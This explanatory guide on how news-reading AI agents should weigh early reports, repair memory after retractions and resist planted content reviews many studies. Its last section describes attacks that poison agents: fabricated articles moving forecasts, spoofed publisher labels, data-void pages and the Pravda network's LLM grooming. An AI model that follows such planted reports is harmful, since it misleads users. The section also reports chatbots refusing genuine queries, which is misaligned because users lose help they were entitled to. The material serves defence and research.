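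Community Notes may look faster than fact-checkers partly because their delay is measured from a particular post, which may repeat an old claim. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, took claims that had received helpful notes on X in May 2026 and looked for the same claims on Bluesky, a rival network. Of the 916 matching posts, 48% appeared after a helpful note already existed on X. The rest appeared a median of about 12 hours before the note. An agent that checks only the post it is reading would miss notes that already exist elsewhere, so it should also search for the claim.

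None of these corrections can replace the figures of Zubiaga and colleagues in the silence calculation, because it also depends on how quickly true claims are confirmed. X displays only Community Notes that flag a post as misleading, never ones that confirm it. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Volunteers had written notes supporting 1,557 of them, but readers would not have seen those notes on the posts.

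A missing Community Note is slight evidence that a post is true. Suppose a note eventually appears on 10% of false posts and 1% of true ones. The absence of a note has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, which raises the probability that a post is true from 0.70 to only 0.72. The effect is even smaller in the first few hours, when almost no notes have appeared.

### Whether the figures from the 2010s still hold

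The newer studies measure how quickly corrections appear but don't compare true rumours with false ones, so they can test only part of the 2016 result. They show that the first reaction to a false post now comes very early. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that comments disputing or checking a post had a median delay of 6 minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the creation of the first note. A single such comment is weak evidence that a post is false, because ordinary posts attract them too. By the time a first note typically appeared, posts that later displayed a note had a median of 15.5 such comments, compared with 4 for posts without notes or requests for notes.

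Chatbots respond even sooner. Grok answered the requests studied in *Fact-check?* with a median delay of 59 seconds. Of the 968 posts that displayed a note when the researchers collected their data, only 55 had displayed it before the first request to Grok. But a chatbot's answer doesn't settle a rumour, since it may be based on the same early reports that the agent has read.

Volunteers and AI programs also write notes sooner than they used to. On health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict from the raters. In *Better with Experience* (2026), the first note took 6.1 to 7.1 hours, depending on the type of post, but the verdict still took another 6.4 to 7.3. The two studies used different sets of posts, so the comparison is rough.

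AI explains part of the increase in supply. X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025, and the daily number of helpful notes has since risen by 86%, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The researchers run Community Notes for X's owner, SpaceXAI. Their own AI writer produced 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026. When another writer also proposed a note on the same post, theirs was first 60% of the time. But the median post was already 185 minutes old when it entered the largest feed that AI writers work from, because X waits for signs that users doubt a post.

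People still have to rate the notes, and their ratings have become the bottleneck. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found that AI-written notes took a median of 7.4 hours to be rated helpful, compared with 5.9 hours for human-written ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Arora and colleagues calculate that the number of submitted notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

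X published about 11% of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte studied from November 2025 to August 2026. In a wider set, Laprevotte identified 178,783 notes whose ratings were favourable enough for publication but too few in number. Among the older ones, 69% received no further ratings from established raters after three days. At that point, the absence of a published note mainly shows that raters have stopped rating it.

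False rumours probably still take longer to settle than true ones, as in the 2016 result, because proving that something didn't happen is as hard as it was then. The medians of 2 hours for true rumours and 14 for false ones are much less reliable, and the inference is sensitive to them. If false rumours now settled in a median of 4 hours while true ones still took 2, then 6 hours of silence would lower the probability of truth from 0.70 to 0.45, instead of to 0.28 with the 2016 medians. If both 2016 medians had halved, to 1 and 7 hours, the probability would fall to 0.06.

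An operator can replace these figures with its own by recording when each rumour the agent encounters appeared, when it settled and whether it proved true. The records should separate kinds of claim, since a company's bankruptcy and a dictator's health settle at very different speeds. They should also include rumours that are still open. If 40 out of 100 resignation rumours never settle and the operator drops them from the records, the agent will expect every true rumour to be confirmed and will greatly overestimate how strongly silence counts against a rumour.

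## Undoing an update when a report proves false

An agent that updates quickly will sometimes believe false reports, and the harm depends largely on how long it believes them. In the finance minister example, the agent that accepts a single newspaper report believes 60 real resignations and 90 false ones over 1,000 mornings, while the agent that waits for a second newspaper believes 36 real ones and 9 false ones. Suppose each agent saves the reports it accepts in a memory that lasts across conversations, and the ministry confirms or denies every report three hours later. Each agent then corrects most of its false notes, but the ones it misses stay in memory for 30 days.

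The faster agent learns of 24 more real resignations three hours early, a gain of 72 hours. The last column is the agent's extra hours of false belief divided by 72. The faster rule is worth using only if an hour of missing a real resignation is more than that many times as bad as an hour of believing a false one.

| False notes the agent fails to correct | Hours of false belief, one report | Hours of false belief, two reports | Ratio needed |
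|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 915 | 92 | 11 |
| 10% | 6,723 | 672 | 84 |

An agent can reasonably update its beliefs early on many kinds of news if it can undo all its mistakes, but it seldom can if a tenth of them stay in its memory.

### Retracted information in human memory

When a source retracts information, people often fail to undo the update completely. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water, and later read that no evidence incriminated the company. They still tended to agree that the company should take responsibility. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect persists even in people who remember the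 correction. The effect may be weaker for some kinds of judgement. *Did he or didn’t he?* tested impressions of a person and found a small effect in one experiment and none in two others.

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested when a correction works best. They showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines and asked how accurate each one was. Participants saw a "true" or "false" tag just before, alongside or just after each headline, except for a control group that saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags. Tags shown after the headline had reduced misclassification by 25.3%, and tags alongside it had reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand increased misclassification by 6.6% in the first experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the second.

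Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and its correction, and that the correction fades. If people instead refused to give up a first impression, the early tag should have worked best, because they would not yet have formed one. A tag that arrives after a reader has made a guess works as feedback, which is easier to remember. In the experiment, that tag arrived within moments of the headline, so the results do not show that waiting hours to correct a claim works better. Repeating the original claim in a correction can also help. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, retracted information had less influence when the retraction reminded readers of what they had first read.

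If an agent stores a claim and its correction as separate notes, a later search can return the claim without the correction, even though the stored correction does not fade as it would in a person's memory.

### Chatbots before and after a fact check

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking chatbots about the claims it was checking, once just before publishing its article on each claim and again afterwards. It tested Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models through their developer APIs. In five months it logged 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and 6 from after. Most concerned pictures and videos. For instance, Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks.

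Models often corrected their errors after a fact check was published. Every model that had accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window then answered correctly, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok used a fact check to identify a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called it real. Five of the six errors found after publication had persisted in at least one model. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

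Full Fact lists errors without saying how many questions it asked, so its counts can't be used to calculate an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that the developer interfaces differ from what most users see. Google added that the claims were "consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest shows that corrections reach the consumer product, but not how the product would have answered before the articles appeared.

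*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examined 2,268 responses from four leading models about 63 older fabrications from eight documented influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses, repeated it in 3%, and left the user unable to tell whether it was true in the other 16%. They rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the rest. Even a single fact check could move a model from hedging to outright rejection. The models' answers echoed the wording of published corrections, which suggests that the models had learned those corrections in training. Part of the 17-point gap may instead arise because fact-checkers may favour claims that are easier to refute.

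In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the harder task of reproducing the fact-checking site PolitiFact's ratings of about 6,000 claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six ratings equally. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the Gemini models' scores. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best standard model scored 0.90.

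That last score is a poor measure of the models' ability to weigh evidence, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The retrieval system placed the right summary among the first six 98% of the time, so a model mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. The result is still useful for an agent that must undo a belief, because the models usually accepted an authoritative correction once they had it.

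### Why the audits differ

The audits differed in how easily a model could draw on a correction. Full Fact asked its first question before its own article existed, and a false claim can circulate for hours or days before any correction appears. The influence operations were already documented, so fact checks had had time to enter the training data. The claims that DeVerna and colleagues tested also had published fact checks, but a model without search had to produce the exact rating from its training data, and Gemini's search rarely produced a useful citation. The audits also set different tasks, and a model that reliably rejects fabrications can still score badly when it has to choose between "False" and "Pants on Fire".

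An agent should keep the date and status of every report it stores, since the text alone may not reveal which version is current. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European law that the EU had published with a serious error, and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time.

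Training does not reliably supply corrections. Gracia found that a legal dataset used to train models lacked 1,989 of 2,082 testable corrections and still contained the original errors. Similarly, when *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three models on 161 high-profile retracted scientific papers, each model described at least 82% of them as not retracted. An agent that has relied on a breaking report should therefore search again for a correction to it.

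All these audits score a single answer to a question, so they test whether a correction reaches the model but not whether an agent can find and repair the conclusions it has already drawn.

### A note that outlasts its source

Suppose that at 9:20 the agent reads the newspaper's report and writes three notes in its memory:

1. The finance minister has resigned.
2. Parliament will postpone Thursday's budget vote.
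3. The user should wait until after the vote to buy government bonds.

At noon the newspaper withdraws its report, and the agent corrects the first note. On Wednesday the user asks when the budget vote will take place. The agent searches its memory and finds the second note, which mentions neither the minister nor the newspaper. It tells the user that Parliament has postponed the vote.

To prevent this, the agent has to record which reports and earlier notes each note is based on. It can then follow the links from the withdrawn report to the first note, then to the second, then to the third. Computer scientists have built programs that do this since the 1970s. The truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979 stores the justification for every conclusion and withdraws the conclusion if the justification fails. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace the idea to Doyle's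 system and adapt it to agents, whose notes are in ordinary language.

The agent can follow the links to find which notes to reconsider, but some of them may still be right. If Parliament's own website has announced a postponement because of a strike, the agent should keep the second note and change only its justification.

The same applies to probabilities. Suppose two independent newspapers have raised the agent's probability of a resignation to 0.80, and the first then withdraws its report because its informant had confused two ministers. The report no longer counts as evidence, so the agent divides the odds by that report's likelihood ratio of 6 and returns to 0.40. If the second newspaper had copied the first, the agent would discard both reports and return to the original 0.10. A denial from the ministry, by contrast, is new evidence against the resignation, with its own likelihood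 ratio, and can take the probability below 0.10. An agent that stored only "0.80" could not undo the earlier updates, which is another reason for the notebook described earlier to list the articles behind each probability.

### Withdrawing a reason without withdrawing the conclusion

When one reason for a conclusion is withdrawn, language models often drop the conclusion even if another reason still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and every model chose B. The researchers then withdrew B's priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score, they correctly kept B only 46.7% of the time.

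Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the second figure to 74.5%. Telling them explicitly to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding about three percentage points on average across four kinds of task. Fine-tuning worked better, but the gains carried over poorly to other subjects. The tested models have at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the strongest models may well do better. Still, the mistake is easy to make with news. When one newspaper retracts a true story, an agent may drop it even though three other reporters have confirmed it independently.

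Ordinary software can prevent much of this. It can remove the withdrawn report and have the model judge the claim again using only the remaining reports, in a new conversation where the model's earlier answer can't influence the new one.

### Tests of agent memory

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how outdated conclusions left in memory affect an agent's accuracy. They gave the agent 24 facts about fictional companies and ports, six of them wrong, and later corrected the wrong ones. The agent stored conclusions it drew from the facts. When an outdated conclusion stayed in memory beside the corrected fact, the agent answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly. When the researchers removed the conclusion, accuracy rose to 99.6%. The loss of accuracy was greater in a public test where each answer depended on a chain of facts. On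 questions where a correction had broken the chain, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 92% correctly if it had stored no intermediate conclusions and 55% if it had stored them and kept the outdated ones.

Memory products in wide use keep many conclusions drawn from a report after it proves false. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced sources in six memory systems and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the summaries, saved results and procedures built from those sources remained available to the agent. Their own method first withdraws everything that depends on the changed source, then rebuilds what it can and checks each item before returning it to use. With this method, none of the affected items remained available, but only because the researchers gave the system a complete record of what depended on what. Withdrawing items first suits breaking news, because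 saying for a few minutes that the date of a vote is being rechecked does less harm than repeating a false date.

Marking a note as withdrawn is not enough if the agent can still retrieve it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored an old company rule, such as one letting a single reviewer approve a software release, beside its replacement and marked the old rule as revoked. Graphiti, a memory system, returned the revoked rule by default and ranked it first in every scenario, because it ranks notes by similarity to the question. Another system, mem0, did the same when the researchers switched off its standard filter. With these two systems, agents followed the revoked rule in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, since the text it received did not show which rule was outdated. Filtering out revoked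 notes before the model saw them reduced the rate to zero.

A filter can remove a withdrawn claim only if someone has marked it as withdrawn, and news seldom arrives with such marks. When Shen and colleagues stated the change of rule in ordinary prose, three of the five systems failed to record the revocation in any of nine scenarios. The other two recorded it in four and six. News that undermines an earlier claim often doesn't mention it. For example, a report that the finance minister chaired a meeting at 2 p.m. may say nothing about the morning's resignation story. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests 400 scenarios of this kind from a user's daily life, such as a broken leg that makes an old note about cycling to work obsolete. The best model evaluated answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Systems often retrieved the new fact but failed to act on it. Newer models have appeared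 since, but an operator should not assume that an agent will notice an unannounced correction. It is safer to have the agent compare each new report with its stored claims about the same person or event.

### Keeping the old version

Overwriting a false note destroys information that the agent may need. For example, a user may want to know why the agent advised on Monday against buying bonds, and the reason is in a note that has since proved false. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a system that rewrote its notes in place answered only 42% of questions about earlier states correctly, while their own system, which marked old notes and kept them, answered all of them correctly.

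Corrections can also be wrong. A ministry may deny a resignation at noon and confirm it at six. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory that shows the agent one current value for each fact but keeps every replaced value and its source. If the denial proves false, the agent can restore its earlier belief in the resignation and the conclusions that followed from it.

Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact had become wrong, so an agent may not need to rebuild hundreds of notes after each correction. They had a language model record which facts materially supported each conclusion. At the deepest level of reasoning they tested, following these links reached only half of the downstream conclusions but at least 95% of the wrong ones, compared with about two thirds for the same number of links chosen at random.

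Half the links can be enough because some conclusions have more support than they need. Suppose a resignation and a strike would each be enough to postpone the vote, and the agent has accepted reports of both but linked its note about the postponement only to the resignation. If the strike report proves false, the note is still right. If the resignation report proves false, the agent follows the link to the note, works out the answer again, and finds that the strike is still enough to postpone the vote. This reasoning holds for facts that are simply true or false. When reports are uncertain, losing either one lowers the probability of a postponement, so a news agent should link a conclusion to every report that affected it.

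The evidence that following links improves final answers is still weak. When Wang and colleagues switched off this step in their system, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Each test case held only six earlier notes, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. An agent with thousands of notes is much less likely to see it without following links.

In Chae and colleagues' experiments, the longer a wrong fact went uncorrected, the more conclusions the agent built on it, and the less it helped to correct the fact alone. An agent that updates early on unconfirmed reports should therefore recheck them often and avoid storing conclusions drawn from them until it has done so. Its operator can extend the replay test described earlier to stories that proved false by letting the agent take notes, supplying the retraction, and asking the next day about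 matters that depended on the story. The share of answers that are still wrong gives a rough estimate of the first column in the table above, and therefore of how early the agent can safely believe a report.

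## Reports planted to mislead the agent

In the earlier calculations, false reports were accidents, such as a bad tip or an old article with no date. When people plant them, the chance of a false report depends on who would gain if the agent believed it.

Suppose a trader has bet against government bonds, which will fall if investors think the finance minister has resigned. The newspaper's report normally has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.10 = 6 and raises the agent's belief from 0.10 to 0.40. Now suppose that on mornings when the minister has not resigned and the newspaper has made no mistake of its own, there is a 0.20 chance that the trader fools it with a forged letter. The probability of a false report rises to

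0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28.

The ratio falls to 0.60/0.28 = 2.1, and the report raises the agent's belief to only 0.19. If the forgery works half the time, the ratio is 1.1 and the report is almost worthless as evidence, even though the newspaper is as careful as before. In the earlier source reliability model, the trader has raised *a*, the chance of a baseless "yes".

A predictable update policy makes the agent easier to mislead. Suppose the agent sells bonds once its probability passes 0.95, and it gives every newspaper report a likelihood ratio of 6. Three reports take the odds from 1/9 to 216/9, a probability of 0.96, so anyone who learns the rule knows that three false reports are enough to trigger the sale. The operator may have measured the ratio accurately, but with data from a period when nobody had a reason to fool the agent.

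A source's interests can also make its report more credible. A government that would rather hide a resignation has little reason to announce a false one, so its admission is good evidence. An agent should give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a notice on the ministry's own website, and much less to a large number of articles, which take almost no effort to produce.

### Data voids

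*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term for which relevant information is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. The most dangerous data voids involve topics on which only interested parties have published, because an agent that searches for them will find nothing else.

Breaking news creates such voids. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit then set out to link the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, and within hours their claim had reached the first page of search results. Newsweek ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut it off after "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". Golebiewski and boyd argue that somebody has to publish reliable information on the topic, because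 new bad pages can replace any that are removed.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can be misled in data voids, which are topics with little reliable information online. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as one that all the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red, and published one web page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Pages with claims about a recent event were the most likely to appear. Only 27% of the answers that used a planted page included a warning. Sceptical questions led to more warnings, but the study found no clear evidence that they made the chatbots less likely to use the page.

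The test differs from the first hour of a real story. The pages had been online for weeks, whereas search engines can take a day or two to find a new page. Nobody else had reason to write about the colour of the aircraft, but a real disaster soon attracts reporters. One invented claim was about a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and its page appeared in only one of nine answers.

### Fabricated articles and forecasts

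*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured how far fabricated news moves an agent's probabilities. It used 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Each of the three forecasting systems tested searched the archive for articles from the 60 days before the forecast date, rated them for relevance and summarised the best. Each system then made five forecasts and kept the median. The systems ran on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

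The researchers had a language model write articles supporting a chosen answer, then added them to their own copy of the archive. They counted a forecast as eligible if it began on the opposite side of 0.5 from that answer. The table shows the results for the basic system when the planted articles supported "yes".

| Fabricated articles per question | Eligible forecasts that crossed 0.5 |
|---|---|
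| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

In another test they tried to push every forecast away from its starting value, and five articles moved about 70% of them across 0.5. One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. It did not, but five fabricated articles raised the forecast from 0.15 to 0.95.

Some forecasts would have crossed 0.5 without an attack. When the researchers ran the basic system twice on the same real news, 12% crossed 0.5 by chance. Extra articles on a topic might also move a forecast whatever they say, so the researchers ran a placebo test with five invented articles per question that gave both sides equal weight. These moved 30% of eligible forecasts to "yes", because the small models tended to treat any coverage of an event as a sign that it would happen. The slant of the attack's five fabricated articles therefore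 accounts for 44 of the 74 percentage points.

No control added just one balanced article, so an unknown part of the 56% also comes from adding an article of any kind. But the control may remove too much, because the "balanced" article about Tether reported invented subpoenas and a past shortfall in reserves, which are evidence of insolvency.

A more cautious version of the system kept at most five articles per question instead of ten and required a higher relevance rating. It was also instructed to rely heavily on base rates and to be sceptical of single-source reports. On real news, its Brier score was 0.184, better than the basic system's 0.250. But five fabricated articles moved its forecasts towards "yes" by 0.22 more than the placebo did, compared with 0.18 for the basic system.

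The fabricated articles averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance and the real ones 3.4, so the stricter filter removed mostly real articles. Fabricated articles made up 3.7 of the 5 that the cautious system kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the basic system. A relevance filter tests whether an article addresses the question, so an article written to answer the question passes easily.

**Publisher labels.** The average shift was 0.21 whether the fabricated articles carried the name of a major news agency, an obscure site or a common outlet. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues, who found that models favour some kinds of source over others. But Lu and Zhang's systems reduced each article to bullet points before forecasting, which may have removed the publisher's name. Operators should check that source information reaches the step where the model forms its belief.

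The systems forecast poorly even before the attack. Only 15% of the questions ended in "yes", and always answering 0.15 would have earned a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of the systems achieved. Searching real news made the basic system worse, taking its score from 0.159 to 0.250. False articles that pushed its forecasts towards "no" improved them. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger deployed systems may be more sceptical, so the percentages they report are not estimates for current products.

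Newer models vary greatly in how well they resist planted reports. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models to recommend products and services, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31%. Guerra and colleagues had found no clear difference between models, but they counted an attack as successful whenever the planted page appeared, even with a warning. Models seem to differ more in whether they endorse a false page than in whether they show it.

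### What the defences achieved

A list of trusted publishers worked very well against fabricated articles from unknown sites. When Lu and Zhang restricted the basic system to the 2,000 most frequent publishers in the archive, only 14% of eligible forecasts crossed 0.5, about as many as would by chance. Accuracy on real news did not fall. But the system relied on unverified publisher labels, and when the fabricated articles carried the names of listed publishers, 77% of forecasts crossed 0.5.

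An operator can make such a list more reliable by checking each page's web address or the publisher's digital signature. The list still cannot help when a trusted newspaper falls for a forged letter, and it excludes reliable local outlets that publish too little to qualify.

Another defence was to forecast separately from each document and take the median. This improved the score on real news from 0.250 to 0.222. With one fabricated article per question, 18% of eligible forecasts crossed 0.5, not far above chance, but with five, 52% did. The median came from about seven forecasts, so one bad forecast barely affects it but five determine it.

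Grouping reports by origin, as recommended earlier, would help if the agent could tell that one person had written all five articles, but an attacker has every reason to hide this. Chen and colleagues found that showing Gemini 3 Flash the same false source several times had no more effect than showing it once. When the false sources seemed independent, however, the model endorsed the attacker's choice 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three.

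Telling models to examine sources and cross-check claims helped somewhat. When Chen and colleagues gave these instructions to three of the more vulnerable models, endorsement fell from 31% to 25%, from 20% to 13% and from 17% to 6%. Screening for machine-written text is less dependable. In Lu and Zhang's tests, it caught every fabricated article at first but missed most of them after their style was changed.

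An agent that is too suspicious may also reject true reports. Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models about add-ons for OpenClaw, which is real but recent agent software. With genuine search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases, while GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly every time. With false results that promoted an invented add-on, Claude refused in all ten cases and GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten. An agent faces the same difficulty in the first minutes after something real happens, when the event has as little reliable coverage as a hoax would.

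Lu and Zhang also suggest comparing the agent's forecasts with a market or a crowd. A prediction market put Tether's chance of insolvency at 0.09, so a jump in the agent's forecast to 0.95 could have triggered a review. The market might be slow to react to real news, so the disagreement is a reason to search again rather than to adopt the market's price.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Tests of consumer chatbots on real propaganda had more reassuring results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, then put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

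On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the premise.

NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, and in this comparison a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, although the summaries debunked most of the falsehoods. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Microsoft Bing's usually failed and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

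Google disagreed with the method, arguing that "many of the so-called 'failed' responses provided useful context and links". It also called the questions rare and unlike normal use. The first objection somewhat weakens the figure of three quarters, because NPR did not count mixed answers as debunking. In one mixed answer, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph. The objection matters less to the comparison with search engines, because that comparison counted only complete failures. Google is right that the test can't measure how often ordinary users meet such falsehoods, but it does show how the products respond when users ask about them.

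NewsGuard had already written fact checks of all 15 stories, and some of the stories were months old. The test is therefore a better guide to how chatbots handle known propaganda than to how they handle a falsehood in the first hour after it appears.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and researchers believe its main purpose is to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Some call this tactic *LLM grooming*. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

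Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure than NewsGuard. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the citation to support a falsehood.

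Nearly all of those citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these gaps in coverage, called data voids, explain the citations better than a successful effort to groom the models does. But the two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes on thousands of obscure topics will be the only source on some of them.

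State media can also reach an agent when there is no void to exploit. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 35% of Russian-language answers, 10% of English ones and 4% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented topics. The answers were generally factual, so these citations often did no more than send readers to a state outlet that wasn't labeled as one.

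The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. The Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of their answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%, while Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers on such claims, and Mistral in about 34%.

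One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers, ranging from no evidence of a capture to a plain yes. The ministry would want to announce a capture whether or not it had happened, so its statement is weak evidence. A Ukrainian admission that the village had fallen would be much stronger evidence.

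GDI also tried blocking 191 known propaganda sites. These sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed: 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result fits Golebiewski and boyd's argument that removing bad sources leaves the void in place.

### Western and Chinese chatbots

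*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that NewsGuard compared seven Chinese chatbots with ten Western ones on false claims that favour China. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time and the Western ones 24% of the time. NewsGuard attributes most of the difference to refusals. The Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

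Assuming the failure rates counted every refusal as a failure, the gap is smaller among the questions the chatbots answered: the Chinese ones failed on about 38% and the Western ones on about 24%. DeepSeek, for instance, wrongly confirmed that China had blockaded four Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025. A refusal doesn't plant a false belief, but it is a poor kind of abstention when the model withholds reliable evidence because the subject is politically sensitive.

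An earlier NewsGuard test separated the effect of language from the effect of subject. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), 11 chatbots, all but one of them Western, answered questions in English and Mandarin about ten false claims. The table shows how often they repeated the claims.

| Language of the question | Claims about the West | Claims about Taiwan |
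|---|---|---|
| English | 15% | 33% |
| Mandarin | 25% | 38% |

NewsGuard says the likely explanation is that foreign outlets report little of Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media as a main source. Each column has only five claims, so some of the difference may come from which claims were chosen. But the pattern agrees with a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich. According to NPR, he found that AI tools present false information more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

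### Why controlled attacks and field tests disagree

A planted report misleads an agent only if the agent finds it and believes it. Controlled attacks mostly measure whether the agent believes it. Chen and colleagues guaranteed that the false pages would appear in the results, and Lu and Zhang's systems retrieved 84% of the fabricated articles. In real use, the agent often doesn't see the planted page. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, chatbots cited a Pravda site in 8% of answers, and 12% of those answers used it to support a falsehood, which is about 1% of all answers.

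The tests also differ in what else the agent could find:

| Test | False report | Reliable coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | Added to the archive | Real articles on the topic, but no rebuttals of the new claims |
| Chen and colleagues | Placed in the search results | Seven to nine real results beside it |
| Guerra and colleagues | One page on the live web | Almost none |
| GDI | Already on Kremlin-aligned sites | Little or none |
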